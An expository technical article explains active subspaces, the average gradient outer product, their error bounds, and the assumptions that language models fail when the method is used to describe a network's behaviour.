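# Active subspaces as a description of what a trained network does, and where they fail for large language models

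## What an active subspace is and how it would be applied to a language model

An active subspace is the span of the few input directions along which a function changes most on average. Engineers use active subspaces to study computer simulations that have many inputs and take a long time to run. They find these directions from the simulation's gradients and replace the simulation with a simple function of the coordinates along them. A trained neural network is also a function of many inputs, and its gradients take little computation, so a researcher can apply the same procedure to it. It is less clear whether the result usefully describes the network.

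In the simpler engineering case, a simulation takes a list of numbers (material properties, wind speeds, the dimensions of a part) and returns a *quantity of interest*, which is the output that a decision depends on, such as the drag on a wing. With a hundred inputs, trying every combination of only two values for each would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰. The standard response, as Palar, Saves and colleagues describe in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), is to fit a surrogate model, a function that approximates the simulation's map from inputs to outputs with less computation. But the number of runs needed to fit a surrogate also tends to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so engineers have to reduce the number of inputs before they fit one.

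Active subspaces handle the case where the output depends on a combination of many inputs, none of which matters much alone. Ranking the inputs by importance and keeping the top few works badly in that case, though it works when a few inputs account for most of the variation in the output.

### The sensitivity matrix

The quantity of interest is a function f(x) of m inputs, x = (x₁, …, xₘ). The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the m partial derivatives of f at x. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its inner product with a unit vector w is the slope of f in the direction w.

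The gradient differs from one input to the next, so a summary has to average it somehow. Averaging the gradients directly would be a mistake. Take f(x) = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope is negative on the left, positive on the right and zero on average, although f plainly depends on x. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice*, avoid the cancellation by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before they average:

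C = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

This is the sensitivity matrix. It has m rows and m columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes in xᵢ and xⱼ. The average runs over a probability distribution on the inputs that the engineer picks, so C depends on that distribution as well as on f. (Machine-learning researchers compute the same matrix over a data set and call it the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.)

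C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it has m perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, w₁, …, wₘ, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₘ ≥ 0. Since wᵢ is an eigenvector of length one, λᵢ = wᵢᵀCwᵢ, which expands to the average of (∇fᵀwᵢ)². So λᵢ is the mean squared slope of f in the direction wᵢ.

The first n eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix W₁, and the rest form the columns of W₂. The columns of W₁ span the active subspace, and those of W₂ span the inactive one. Every input x has n active coordinates, y = W₁ᵀx, and m − n inactive coordinates, z = W₂ᵀx. If the eigenvalues for W₂ are all zero, any two inputs with the same y give the same f. If they are small but not all zero, f changes less along z than along y on average, and a theorem bounds the mean squared error of the best approximation of f from y alone by a multiple of the sum of these eigenvalues.

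### The procedure

Nobody can compute C exactly for a real simulation, because every entry is an integral over m dimensions. *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) gives a method based on random sampling. Its steps are as follows, with the fitting step from the earlier paper added at the end.

1. Decide how many eigenvalues to examine, k, and draw N = αk ln(m) inputs at random from the chosen distribution, with α between 2 and 10. For a hundred inputs and k = 6, that means roughly 55 to 280 draws.
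2. Run the simulation at each of these inputs and compute the gradient there.
3. Average the N matrices ∇f ∇fᵀ to estimate C, and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the estimate.
4. Resample the N gradients with replacement, between 100 and 10,000 times, and repeat step 3 for each resample. The spread of the results (a bootstrap) indicates how stable each eigenvalue is.
5. Plot the eigenvalues with their bootstrap intervals and look for a large gap. The eigenvectors before the gap span the active subspace.
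6. Pick a few points in the active coordinates, run the simulation once for each, and fit a smooth function g to the results, so that f(x) ≈ g(W₁ᵀx).

Step 5 uses a gap in the eigenvalues to choose the number of directions. A common alternative is to keep enough directions to reach some share of the eigenvalue total, say 95%. Constantine and Gleich prefer the gap because the error in the estimated subspace is inversely proportional to it. If the third and fourth eigenvalues are nearly equal, we cannot tell from a finite sample which of the two directions belongs in a three-dimensional active subspace, and the estimate will vary from sample to sample. If there is no gap among the eigenvalues examined, they suggest looking for another kind of structure. They also warn that the bootstrap only reuses the N gradients already computed, so its intervals will look reassuring even if f behaves very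 differently in a region the sample missed.

Constantine and colleagues tested the method on a diffusion equation in which 100 random inputs set the properties of a material from place to place. The quantity of interest was the average of the solution along one edge, and they computed 300 gradients of it. In the version where the material varies over short distances, the second singular value of the matrix of gradients was 0.0055 times the first. The eigenvalues of C are the squares of these singular values, so the second direction had about 0.003% of the mean squared slope of the first. They fitted a surrogate along a single active coordinate to five further runs. Its average relative error was 0.8% on the 300 runs they had set aside for testing.

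A steep drop in the eigenvalues evidently does not guarantee an accurate surrogate. In the version where the material varies over long distances, the second singular value was even smaller, 0.0010 times the first, but the average relative error was 18% with one coordinate and still 11% with five. In both versions, the active subspace did better than a surrogate built on the one or two inputs with the largest slopes at the origin.

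### A function of two inputs

Constantine, Dow and Wang introduce the idea with a function small enough to work by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1.

The partial derivatives are 0.7f and 0.3f, so the gradient is f times the vector (0.7, 0.3). Its length varies with the input, but its direction is always the same. Each matrix ∇f ∇fᵀ is therefore f² times a fixed matrix with rows (0.49, 0.21) and (0.21, 0.09), and C is that fixed matrix times the average of f². If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, that average is about 1.44, and the eigenvalues of C are about 0.84 and exactly 0, so C has rank one. Its first eigenvector is (0.7, 0.3) scaled to length one, or about (0.92, 0.39). Since f is constant in the perpendicular direction (−0.3, 0.7), it becomes a function of one variable once the axes are rotated. A single gradient, computed at any input,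 is enough to find both directions.

Ranking inputs individually misses this. Moving x₁ from 0 to 0.1 raises f from 1 to 1.0725, while moving x₂ by the same amount raises it to 1.0305, so x₁ looks more important. Sobol' indices, a global method, give the same order. Here they measure the variance in the output that each input produces on its own, which is 0.1915 for x₁ and 0.0361 for x₂. Both results are correct, but an engineer who keeps only x₁ because of them will find that, with x₁ fixed, f still varies by a factor of about 1.8 as x₂ crosses its range. Keeping one rotated coordinate instead would lose none of the variation in f.

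Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, point out that the diagonal of C holds a well-known set of sensitivity scores for the separate inputs. In the example, these scores are proportional to 0.49 and 0.09. A ranking of the inputs ignores the off-diagonal entry, 0.21 on the same scale, and so loses the information that the two inputs act through a fixed combination.

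Active subspaces are easy to confuse with principal component analysis (PCA), a more familiar way to reduce many dimensions to few. PCA finds the directions in which the *inputs* vary most. It uses only the covariance of the inputs, so it gives the same answer for every function f. In the two-input example, the inputs vary equally in all directions, so PCA does not single one out, while C picks out (0.7, 0.3). The two methods also differ on the diffusion equation. When the material varied over short distances, a PCA-like decomposition of the random material gave a fifth singular value of 0.977 times the first, which suggests that almost no reduction is possible, but the gradients suggested that one direction was enough. Constantine and colleagues caution that the flat spectrum from the decomposition describes a whole field of material properties, while the steep spectrum from the gradients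 describes a single number computed from that field.

Active subspaces are still related to principal component analysis, because the eigenvectors of the estimated C are the principal components of the gradients, computed without subtracting the mean. For Gaussian inputs, Zahm and colleagues combine information about the gradients and the inputs by weighting C by the covariance of the inputs, so that a direction scores highly only if f is steep along it and the inputs vary along it.

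### Where the method came from

The term "active subspace" comes from a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi, according to *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014). Russi worked on simulations of chemical kinetics and fitted quadratic surrogates on the subspaces he found. Constantine, Dow and Wang adopted the name and added the error analysis in a paper published in a journal in 2014.

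*Data-driven dimensional analysis* (2017) links this matrix to earlier work in statistics. Samarov had studied it as an "average derivative functional", and Hristache and colleagues had used a similar matrix to reduce the number of predictors in a regression. This work belongs to sufficient dimension reduction, in which statisticians look for a few linear combinations of the predictors that keep all the information the predictors contain about the response. Methods in this field include sliced inverse regression and principal Hessian directions.

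A statistician has a fixed set of noisy data and must estimate the unknown function before estimating its slopes, whereas an engineer has the function itself as a program, can run it at any input, and can often differentiate it. A language model with open weights resembles the engineer's program, because anyone can run it on any prompt and compute its gradients by automatic differentiation, without first fitting a statistical model.

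### The parts of a language model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, the token's *embedding*. The model's layers then update these vectors, which are together called the *residual stream*. At each position, a layer computes a result from the current vector and those at earlier positions, then adds the result to the current vector. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write this update as hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ), where hₗ is the residual stream at layer l and Fₗ is what the layer computes. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

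Gemma-2-2B, for example, is a small open model from Google with 26 layers, a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per position, and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Sarkar and Deka (2026) study it in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*.

The *Jacobian* J is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, evaluated at one particular input. For the map from the residual stream at one position in Gemma-2-2B to the logits, J has 256,000 rows and 2,304 columns. If there is only one output, J has a single row, which is the gradient.

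Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what neural networks do and how, can run and differentiate a language model at will, but they lack a description of it that a person can use. A useful description should be compact, with few enough parts for someone to examine. It should also be checkable, with predictions about new inputs that could turn out false. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* similarly calls for "empirically testable proxy tasks". Finally, it should be informative about mechanism, the internal steps by which the network computes its output.

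An active subspace is compact because it consists of a few directions, although three directions in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B are still 6,912 numbers, which nobody can read directly. It also lets us predict that moving the input along the inactive directions should barely change the output. It is much weaker as a description of the mechanism, because C is defined using only the inputs and the slopes of the output, not the computation between them. Engineers have the same problem with surrogate models generally, which Palar and colleagues complain tend to obscure the mechanistic link between the input variables and the physical response.

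### What the researcher has to choose

To find an active subspace of a language model, a researcher has to choose the inputs, the output and a plausible range for the inputs, and the result depends on these choices. An engineer is usually given all three as part of the problem.

The input vector must be able to change by small amounts, so it can't consist of tokens. The token embeddings are the natural substitute, but a 50-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B then has 50 × 2,304 = 115,200 inputs, and almost all points between embeddings correspond to no text. The alternative is the residual stream at one layer and one position, which has only 2,304 inputs. Researchers can also compute C at several layers and compare the results, which recovers a little of the missing information about mechanism.

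Scale is a further complication. Constantine and Gleich assume that the engineer has rescaled the inputs to a common range, so that steps of the same size are comparable in every direction. But in a residual stream, a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. The output may be steep along a direction in which real activations hardly move, and the unweighted C is not adjusted for how far they move.

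The *quantity of interest* might be the log-probability of one answer, the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, the whole vector of logits, or the residual stream at the last layer. A single number takes little compute, since one backward pass gives its whole gradient, but it limits the description to one behaviour. The full logits cover everything the model might output next, but take much more compute.

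The prompts serve as the probability distribution on the inputs. With one prompt and one scalar output, the average in C has only one term, ∇f ∇fᵀ, which has rank one (or zero, if the gradient vanishes). Every network, even one with random weights, therefore has an active subspace of at most one dimension at a single prompt, so finding one is not a discovery. The researcher needs more prompts, random noise around the one prompt, or more than one output. Even with more data, the number of gradients limits the rank of the estimate, so an estimate from 200 scalar gradients can't have rank above 200, whatever the true C is like.

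If the input is the embeddings, averaging over different prompts mixes largely unrelated slopes, because the seventh token of one prompt has no particular counterpart in another. Prompts built from a common template avoid this problem, but the description then applies only to prompts that fit the template.

Published studies differ considerably in the map they analyze and the text they sample. Sarkar and Deka compute their matrix for the map from the residual stream at one layer to the logits, using 200 passages of general text. Fernando and Guitchounts use the map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the end of the network, multiplying together the Jacobians of the layers in between, with 1,000 samples from Wikipedia articles. Both studies report a number of effective directions, but there is no reason to expect the two numbers to agree.

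### Many outputs

When the quantity of interest is a vector, the gradient becomes a Jacobian and the sensitivity matrix becomes

C = E[JᵀJ].

This applies the earlier definition to each output and sums the resulting matrices, because JᵀJ is the sum of ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ over the outputs fᵢ. Engineers have tried other ways to pool several outputs, such as averaging their gradients first. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) compares several pooling methods on one synthetic problem and four problems modelled on real ones, and finds that summing the matrices does very well.

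The plain sum assumes that a unit of change in one output matters as much as a unit of change in any other. Zahm and colleagues make this assumption explicit by writing E[JᵀRJ], where the matrix R sets the weights, and they show that the resulting subspace depends on R as well as on f. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a direction that did only this would have no effect on the model's predictions but would still score highly in E[JᵀJ]. A researcher who cares about probabilities should differentiate those instead of the logits, or choose R to reflect changes in probability.

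The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Sarkar and Deka estimate that their matrix requires one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for every input, or about 2,300 passes per input for Gemma-2-2B. They judge this intractable at scale, so they estimate the number of directions indirectly.

E[JᵀJ] differs from the mean Jacobian, E[J], which looks easier to compute. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic use the mean Jacobian to build an interpretability tool called the Jacobian lens. They average the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one over token positions and a thousand prompts, to keep the effects that an activation has across contexts and remove those peculiar to one prompt. But opposite effects cancel in a mean, as they did for f(x) = x². Ostrow and colleagues argue that an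 average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They also split the average Jacobian's response to a direction into three factors: how large the individual responses are, how well they agree across later token positions, and how well they agree across contexts.

C counts a direction's effects whether or not they agree across inputs. For any direction v, and with the same averaging in both, the squared length of E[J]v is at most vᵀCv. So a direction with a large effect in the mean Jacobian must also have a large effect in C, but a direction with little effect in the mean Jacobian may still be highly active. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the singular values of the mean Jacobian to divide the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 into "live" and "quiet" directions. The paper is about sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from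 a large learned dictionary. Its division resembles the one between active and inactive directions, but a quiet direction may have either little effect or large effects that cancel when averaged.

### Counting the directions that matter

The recipe involves looking for a gap between eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues of a large network may well fall off smoothly. Researchers then report a soft count, which summarises how many directions carry the sensitivity and need not be a whole number. Three soft counts are in common use, and all of them equal K when K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Below, pᵢ denotes λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

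| Count | Formula | Eigenvalues 8, 1, 1 | One eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ | 1.25 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | about 1.5 | about 4 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | about 1.9 | about 63 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the total | smallest n that reaches it | 3 | 901 |

If the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, their sum is 10 and the stable rank is 10/8 = 1.25. The sum of their squares is 66, so the participation ratio is 10²/66, or about 1.5. Their shares of the total are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of about 0.64, and the exponential of this entropy is about 1.9. The first two directions account for 90% of the total, so a rule that requires 95% keeps all three.

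As in the table, the stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, and the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows the second of these inequalities. The disagreement between the measures is harmless with three eigenvalues but matters when there is a long tail of small ones, as the last column shows. The effective rank responds more strongly to the tail than the participation ratio does, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes the same point about these two measures in another setting. Someone could quote the 2 to call the last spectrum low-dimensional or the 901 to deny it, and either number would be correctly calculated. The thousand small directions together hold half the total, so discarding them because each is tiny could be a serious error.

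Two studies may also use the same name for different calculations. Sarkar and Deka define their number of directions as the effective rank of C, but they also report a participation ratio computed from scores for the separate features of a sparse autoencoder, rather than from the eigenvalues of C. Effective rank can itself be calculated in two ways. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) computes it from the singular values of a matrix and mentions that their squares could be used instead. For a Jacobian J at a single prompt, the squares are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which Fernando and Guitchounts use. If those eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.9 when computed from them and about 2.6 when computed from the singular values.

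## Theory: what the error bound promises and what it assumes

A steep drop in the eigenvalues is useful only if some function of the leading coordinates approximates f closely. One theorem relates the eigenvalues to the error of that approximation. Its proof is short and relies on assumptions that a language model only partly satisfies.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose we keep n active coordinates y and discard the other m − n coordinates z. Many inputs share the same y, and f may differ among them. The best single guess for f at a given y is its average over those inputs, F = E[f | y], because no other function of y has a smaller mean squared error. Constantine and colleagues prove that

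E[(f − F)²] ≤ K(λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ),

where K is a constant that depends on how the inputs spread out. The proof has four steps.

1. Group the inputs by y. The mean squared error is the variance of f within a group, averaged over the groups.
2. Within a group, only z changes. A Poincaré inequality, explained below, limits the variance there to K(y) times the mean squared length of W₂ᵀ∇f, the vector of slopes along the discarded coordinates.
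3. Replace K(y) with K, its largest value over all groups, and average over the groups. The error is now at most K times the overall mean squared length of W₂ᵀ∇f.
4. That mean squared length is the trace of W₂ᵀCW₂, which equals λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ.

F is an integral over all the discarded coordinates, so an engineer can only estimate it. Estimating it from N simulation runs at each y multiplies the error bound by 1 + 1/N. The procedure can get by with one run per point because that only doubles the bound. Fitting a surface to those runs adds another error, which the eigenvalues do not bound.

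### Where the constant comes from

A Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a smooth function by a constant times its mean squared slope. A function with gentle slopes can still vary a lot if the inputs cover a long distance, so the constant grows with their spread. For inputs spread evenly over an interval of length ℓ, the constant is ℓ²/π². Half a cosine wave, cos(πx/ℓ), attains this bound exactly, with variance 1/2 and mean squared slope π²/(2ℓ²).

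Constantine and colleagues describe K as depending only on the domain and density of the inputs. This is generally incorrect, according to Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2019), in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*. Step 2 needs the inequality within each group, so K depends on how the discarded directions cut through the density, and therefore on f. For some common inputs, though, one value of K works for every choice of directions:

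| Inputs | K |
|---|---|
| Independent standard Gaussians | 1 |
| Gaussian with covariance Σ | largest eigenvalue of Σ |
| Spread evenly over a convex region of diameter d | at most d²/π² |
| Density between δ and D on such a region | at most (d²/π²)(D/δ) |

(Teixeira Parente and colleagues print d/π in the last two cases, but K has the units of a squared input, so the ratio has to be squared.)

For other inputs there may be no finite K. Their example has two independent inputs, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, and a function that varies mainly along the diagonal, so the retained coordinate is y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Given y, the discarded coordinate is uniformly distributed between −y and y. The constant for that interval is 4y²/π², which has no upper limit because y can be arbitrarily large. If the slopes of f are bounded, a weaker bound still holds, with the sum of the discarded eigenvalues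 raised to a power less than one. With the square root, for instance, a sum of 0.0001 contributes 0.01.

The exponential and Gaussian densities are both log-concave, meaning that their logarithms are concave. The best general constant Teixeira Parente and colleagues knew for such densities was 432 times the sum of the variances of the discarded coordinates, which grows with the number of coordinates. In October 2026, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) removed that growth in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* by proving that the constant is at most a fixed multiple of the largest variance in any single direction. They credit the ideas in the proof mostly to ChatGPT. A concurrent proof by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, gives 25 as the multiple. If 2,300 discarded coordinates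 are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within every group, K falls from about a million to 25. The example with exponential inputs still has no finite K, because the variance within a group there is y²/3, which has no upper limit.

### A slightly wrong subspace

The bound above uses the exact eigenvectors of C, but a researcher has only estimates of them. If the estimated matrix of eigenvectors differs from the true one by at most ε, Constantine and colleagues show that the bound becomes

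K(ε√(λ₁ + … + λₙ) + √(λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ))².

The kept eigenvalues now add to the error, because a tilted subspace leaves a little of each steep direction among the discarded ones. Suppose the kept eigenvalues sum to 100 and the discarded ones to 0.01. The bound is four times its value with exact eigenvectors when ε = 0.01, a tilt of about half a degree, and 121 times that value when ε = 0.1, a tilt of about six degrees. A steep spectrum therefore makes the result more sensitive to errors in the directions, although the large gap between the kept and discarded eigenvalues makes those directions easier to estimate.

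### Which assumptions hold for a transformer

The theorem requires f to be absolutely continuous, which means that adding up the slopes of f along a line recovers its total change. A step function does not meet this condition. The theorem also requires f to have a finite mean square, the entries of C to be finite, and the inputs to follow a known, bounded density.

The logits of a standard transformer, as a function of continuous embeddings, meet the conditions on f. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that attention, layer normalisation and the softmax are real-analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point. Compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, rely on this property for the whole map from embeddings to scores. The property also holds with GELU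 or SiLU activations, provided that the normalisation adds a small positive number before it divides. The final normalisation limits the length of the vector that the model turns into logits, so the logits are bounded over all embeddings and their mean square is finite. On any bounded set of embeddings, the slopes are also bounded, so C exists.

Networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have kinks, so they are not analytic. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the loss of such an image classifier, as a function of the activations at one layer, has a maximum steepness. For bounded inputs, the loss is therefore absolutely continuous and has a finite mean square, and the paper then applies the error bound. But it does not check that the activations have a density with a finite Poincaré constant. This is a gap because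 a ReLU layer sets many activations to exactly zero, and such activations usually have no density over the full space.

Language models fail the density assumption more plainly. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) notes that a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts. The embeddings of real prompts are therefore isolated points, on which no Poincaré inequality can hold. For example, a smooth function can be flat around the embeddings of two prompts but higher at one than at the other. Both gradients are zero, so C is zero and the bound gives an error of zero, even if we discard every coordinate.

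Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings restores a density. Around a single prompt, with noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, K is σ² and the theorem holds, but it then applies to a cloud of points around that prompt, almost none of which correspond to text. Adding noise around many prompts gives a density made of separate clumps. Nearly all of a function's change can occur in the gaps between clumps, where samples almost never fall, and K grows exponentially with the squared distance between clumps, measured in units of σ. Such a density is not log-concave, so the results from 2026 do not apply. For pooled prompts the bound gives no usable guarantee, so researchers have to measure the error directly.

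### Vector outputs

Zahm and colleagues extend the bound to functions with many outputs and Gaussian inputs. Let Σ be the covariance of the inputs and let R weight the outputs, so that an error vector e counts as eᵀRe. They solve the eigenvalue problem

E[JᵀRJ]v = λΣ⁻¹v

and keep the directions with the largest λ. The mean squared error of the best function of the kept coordinates is at most the sum of the discarded λ. No separate constant is needed, because the covariance is already in the eigenvalues.

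The bound is exact for linear functions. It is never larger than the bound for principal component analysis, which is the square of the steepest slope of f times the sum of the discarded input variances. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, as Zahm and colleagues acknowledge, but only their bound uses information about f beyond its steepest slope.

A small bound on the error in a language model's logits could still allow a large error in the one probability a researcher cares about, if the other 255,999 logits dominate the sum.

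### Simple functions with a flat spectrum

The theorem guarantees a small error when the discarded eigenvalues are small and K is moderate, but large discarded eigenvalues do not imply that f is complicated.

Take f(x) = ½‖x‖², half the squared length of x, with 100 independent standard Gaussian inputs. The gradient at x is x itself, so at each input f changes to first order along only one direction, which points away from the origin. This direction differs from input to input, and averaging over inputs gives C = E[xxᵀ], the identity matrix. All 100 eigenvalues equal 1, the top ten sum to 10% of the total, and the stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank are all 100.

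This example is a special case of one that Zahm and colleagues solve exactly. The variance of f is 50. If we keep ten coordinates, the best function of them has a mean squared error of 45, or 90% of the variance, while the bound is 90. The bound is correct but uninformative, since a constant function would have an error of only 50. No other choice of ten directions would do better.

Yet f depends only on the length of x, which is not a linear function of the inputs. Functions like this are common in language models, since the normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) describes a method that would find this structure. It replaces the linear coordinates W₁ᵀx with a curved map, fitted so that the map's slopes line up with the gradients of f. For ½‖x‖², the one coordinate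 ‖x‖² would be enough. The paper has no way to choose the number of coordinates in advance, so it tries every number and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validation error. The best number depended on the amount of data, and could be two or three with few samples and no reduction at all with many. The curved map is also a new function that someone has to interpret, which gives up part of what made the active subspace attractive as a description.

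The eigenvalues can also favour the wrong direction, as Zahm and colleagues show with sums of sine waves. A two-input example is f = sin(x₁) + ½ sin(4x₂), with standard Gaussian inputs. The second wave is half as high but four times as fast, so its slopes are larger. C is nearly diagonal, with diagonal entries of 0.57 for x₁ and 2.0 for x₂, and its first eigenvector points almost exactly along x₂. Keeping only x₂ retains 78% of the eigenvalue total but only 22% of the variance of f. A rule such as "keep 95% of the eigenvalues" therefore doesn't directly measure how much of the output a description captures. The rule is safest for functions that vary slowly.

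### The answer depends on the units

Suppose we record the first input of ½‖x‖² in a unit ten times larger, so that x₁ = 10u₁. The function has not changed, but a step of one in u₁ is a step of ten in x₁, so the slope along u₁ is ten times the slope along x₁ and its mean square is 100 times as large. The eigenvalues are now 100 for u₁ and 1 for each of the other 99 inputs. The first direction's share of the total rises from 1% to 50%, and the stable rank falls from 100 to 1.99. Someone who saw only this spectrum might well report that the function has one dominant direction.

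Constantine and Gleich assume that every input has the same range, which avoids the problem. But the coordinates of a residual stream have no known ranges, so a researcher has to estimate the ranges from activations.

For Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalue problem with Σ⁻¹ removes the dependence on units. In the example, u₁ has variance 0.01, so its entry in Σ⁻¹ is 100. This cancels the 100 in C, and all the eigenvalues are 1 again. In practice one can compute the eigenvalues of Σ^½CΣ^½, which are the same. Activations are not Gaussian, so the error bound is no longer guaranteed, but the eigenvalues still don't depend on units. If a study reports only the unweighted spectrum of C, readers can't tell how much of its steepness comes from the scale of the activations.

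### How many gradients are enough

The rank of the estimated C cannot exceed the number of scalar gradients used to compute it, so a small sample makes any f look low-rank. For example, take ½‖x‖² with 100 inputs. With ten gradients, the estimated active subspace has ten dimensions and accounts for 100% of the sum of the estimated eigenvalues, although its true share is 10%. With 100 gradients, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 3.8 to almost zero, although the true ones are all 1. With 1,000 gradients, they still range from about 1.7 to 0.5.

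Constantine and colleagues conclude that, if nothing is known about C in advance, at least m gradients are necessary and even these may not suffice. Constantine and Gleich obtain a better result for the leading eigenvalues, under the assumption that no gradient is longer than some length L. To estimate the kth eigenvalue to within a fraction ε, it is enough for the number of gradients to be a sufficiently large multiple of

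(L²/λ₁)(λ₁/λₖ)² ln(m)/ε².

The number of gradients required grows only logarithmically with the dimension m. It also grows with the square of the ratio λ₁/λₖ, so for a fixed λ₁, an eigenvalue λₖ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many gradients.

Suppose a residual stream has 2,304 numbers, the gradients are no longer than 1, the first eigenvalue is 0.5 and the tenth is 0.01. Under the paper's theorem, about 424,000 gradients are enough to guarantee with 95% probability that the estimate of the tenth eigenvalue is at least half its true value. The same paper's rule of thumb, αk ln(m), gives between 155 and 774. The theorem covers the worst case, and most functions probably need far fewer gradients than it specifies, but an analysis that uses a few hundred depends on f being well behaved.

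The difficulty grows if the input is a whole prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, has 4,096,000 inputs, so C has about 1.7 × 10¹³ entries and would occupy 67 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Nobody needs to store it, because the gradients contain the same information. A thousand gradients take up about 16 gigabytes, and the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of their inner products, divided by 1,000, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the estimate of C. But this estimate has rank at most 1,000, so at least 99.97% of its more than four million eigenvalues are zero regardless of the network.

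When the output is a vector, each input contributes a Jacobian, which can have many independent rows, so the limit on the rank is higher. The number of different prompts still limits how well the average represents other text.

### Recovering a subspace from data

Statisticians must estimate f from data before they can differentiate it. They often assume a multi-index model, f(x) = h(Ux), where U has r rows and r is much smaller than the number of inputs, d. The rows of U span the *central subspace*. If the gradients of h over the data span all r dimensions, the central subspace is also the active subspace of the true f.

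Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove that a fitted function can reveal this subspace before it predicts well. They fit the data by kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, and compute the AGOP of the fitted function. Their theorem has several conditions:

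- Every input is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability.
- h is a polynomial, and r stays fixed as d grows.
- The part of h with degree at most p already depends on all r directions.
- No single input carries too much of the central subspace.
- There are d^(p+δ) training examples, with δ between 0 and 1.

With that much data, kernel regression learns only the part of f with degree up to p, and its predictions miss the rest. The top r eigenvectors of the AGOP nevertheless converge to the central subspace as d grows. Accurate prediction would take on the order of d raised to the full degree of f. For a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 inputs whose linear part contains the only relevant direction, that is 100 million examples, whereas with δ = ½ the theorem's regime has 1,000. (These are only orders of magnitude, since the theorem concerns the limit of large d.)

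Zhu and colleagues tested the method with 100 inputs on two polynomials, one with a single relevant direction and one with two. With more data, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the prediction error was still relatively large. They then used the AGOP to stretch the inputs along the estimated directions and refitted the function, a procedure called a recursive feature machine. Several rounds of this substantially reduced both the angle and the prediction error.

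In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) analyze recursive feature machines whose predictor is linear, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and targets from a noisy linear map of low rank. They show that the learned feature matrix differs from its infinite-data counterpart by an amount proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples, so four times as much data halves the error. The error does not build up over the rounds, even though each round reuses the same data.

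These theorems are good evidence that gradients can find a low-dimensional subspace when there is one. But they assume that it exists, while a researcher studying a language model wants to find out whether its output depends on only a few directions. The result of Zhu and colleagues also shows that a function that predicts badly can still yield the right subspace, so finding the subspace does not establish that anyone has an accurate account of f.

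### Checks that could show the description to be wrong

Because the bound guarantees so little for a language model, a proposed active subspace needs direct tests. The first test is whether the kept coordinates predict the output on new inputs. One can fit a function g of those coordinates on one set of prompts, compare g with f on another set, and report the squared error as a share of the variance of f. This requires neither a Poincaré constant nor a density. It would detect the failure in the sine-wave example, where even the best g leaves 78% of the variance unexplained. A large error can mean either that the coordinates are insufficient or that g is a poor fit, so it helps to try more than one kind of function.

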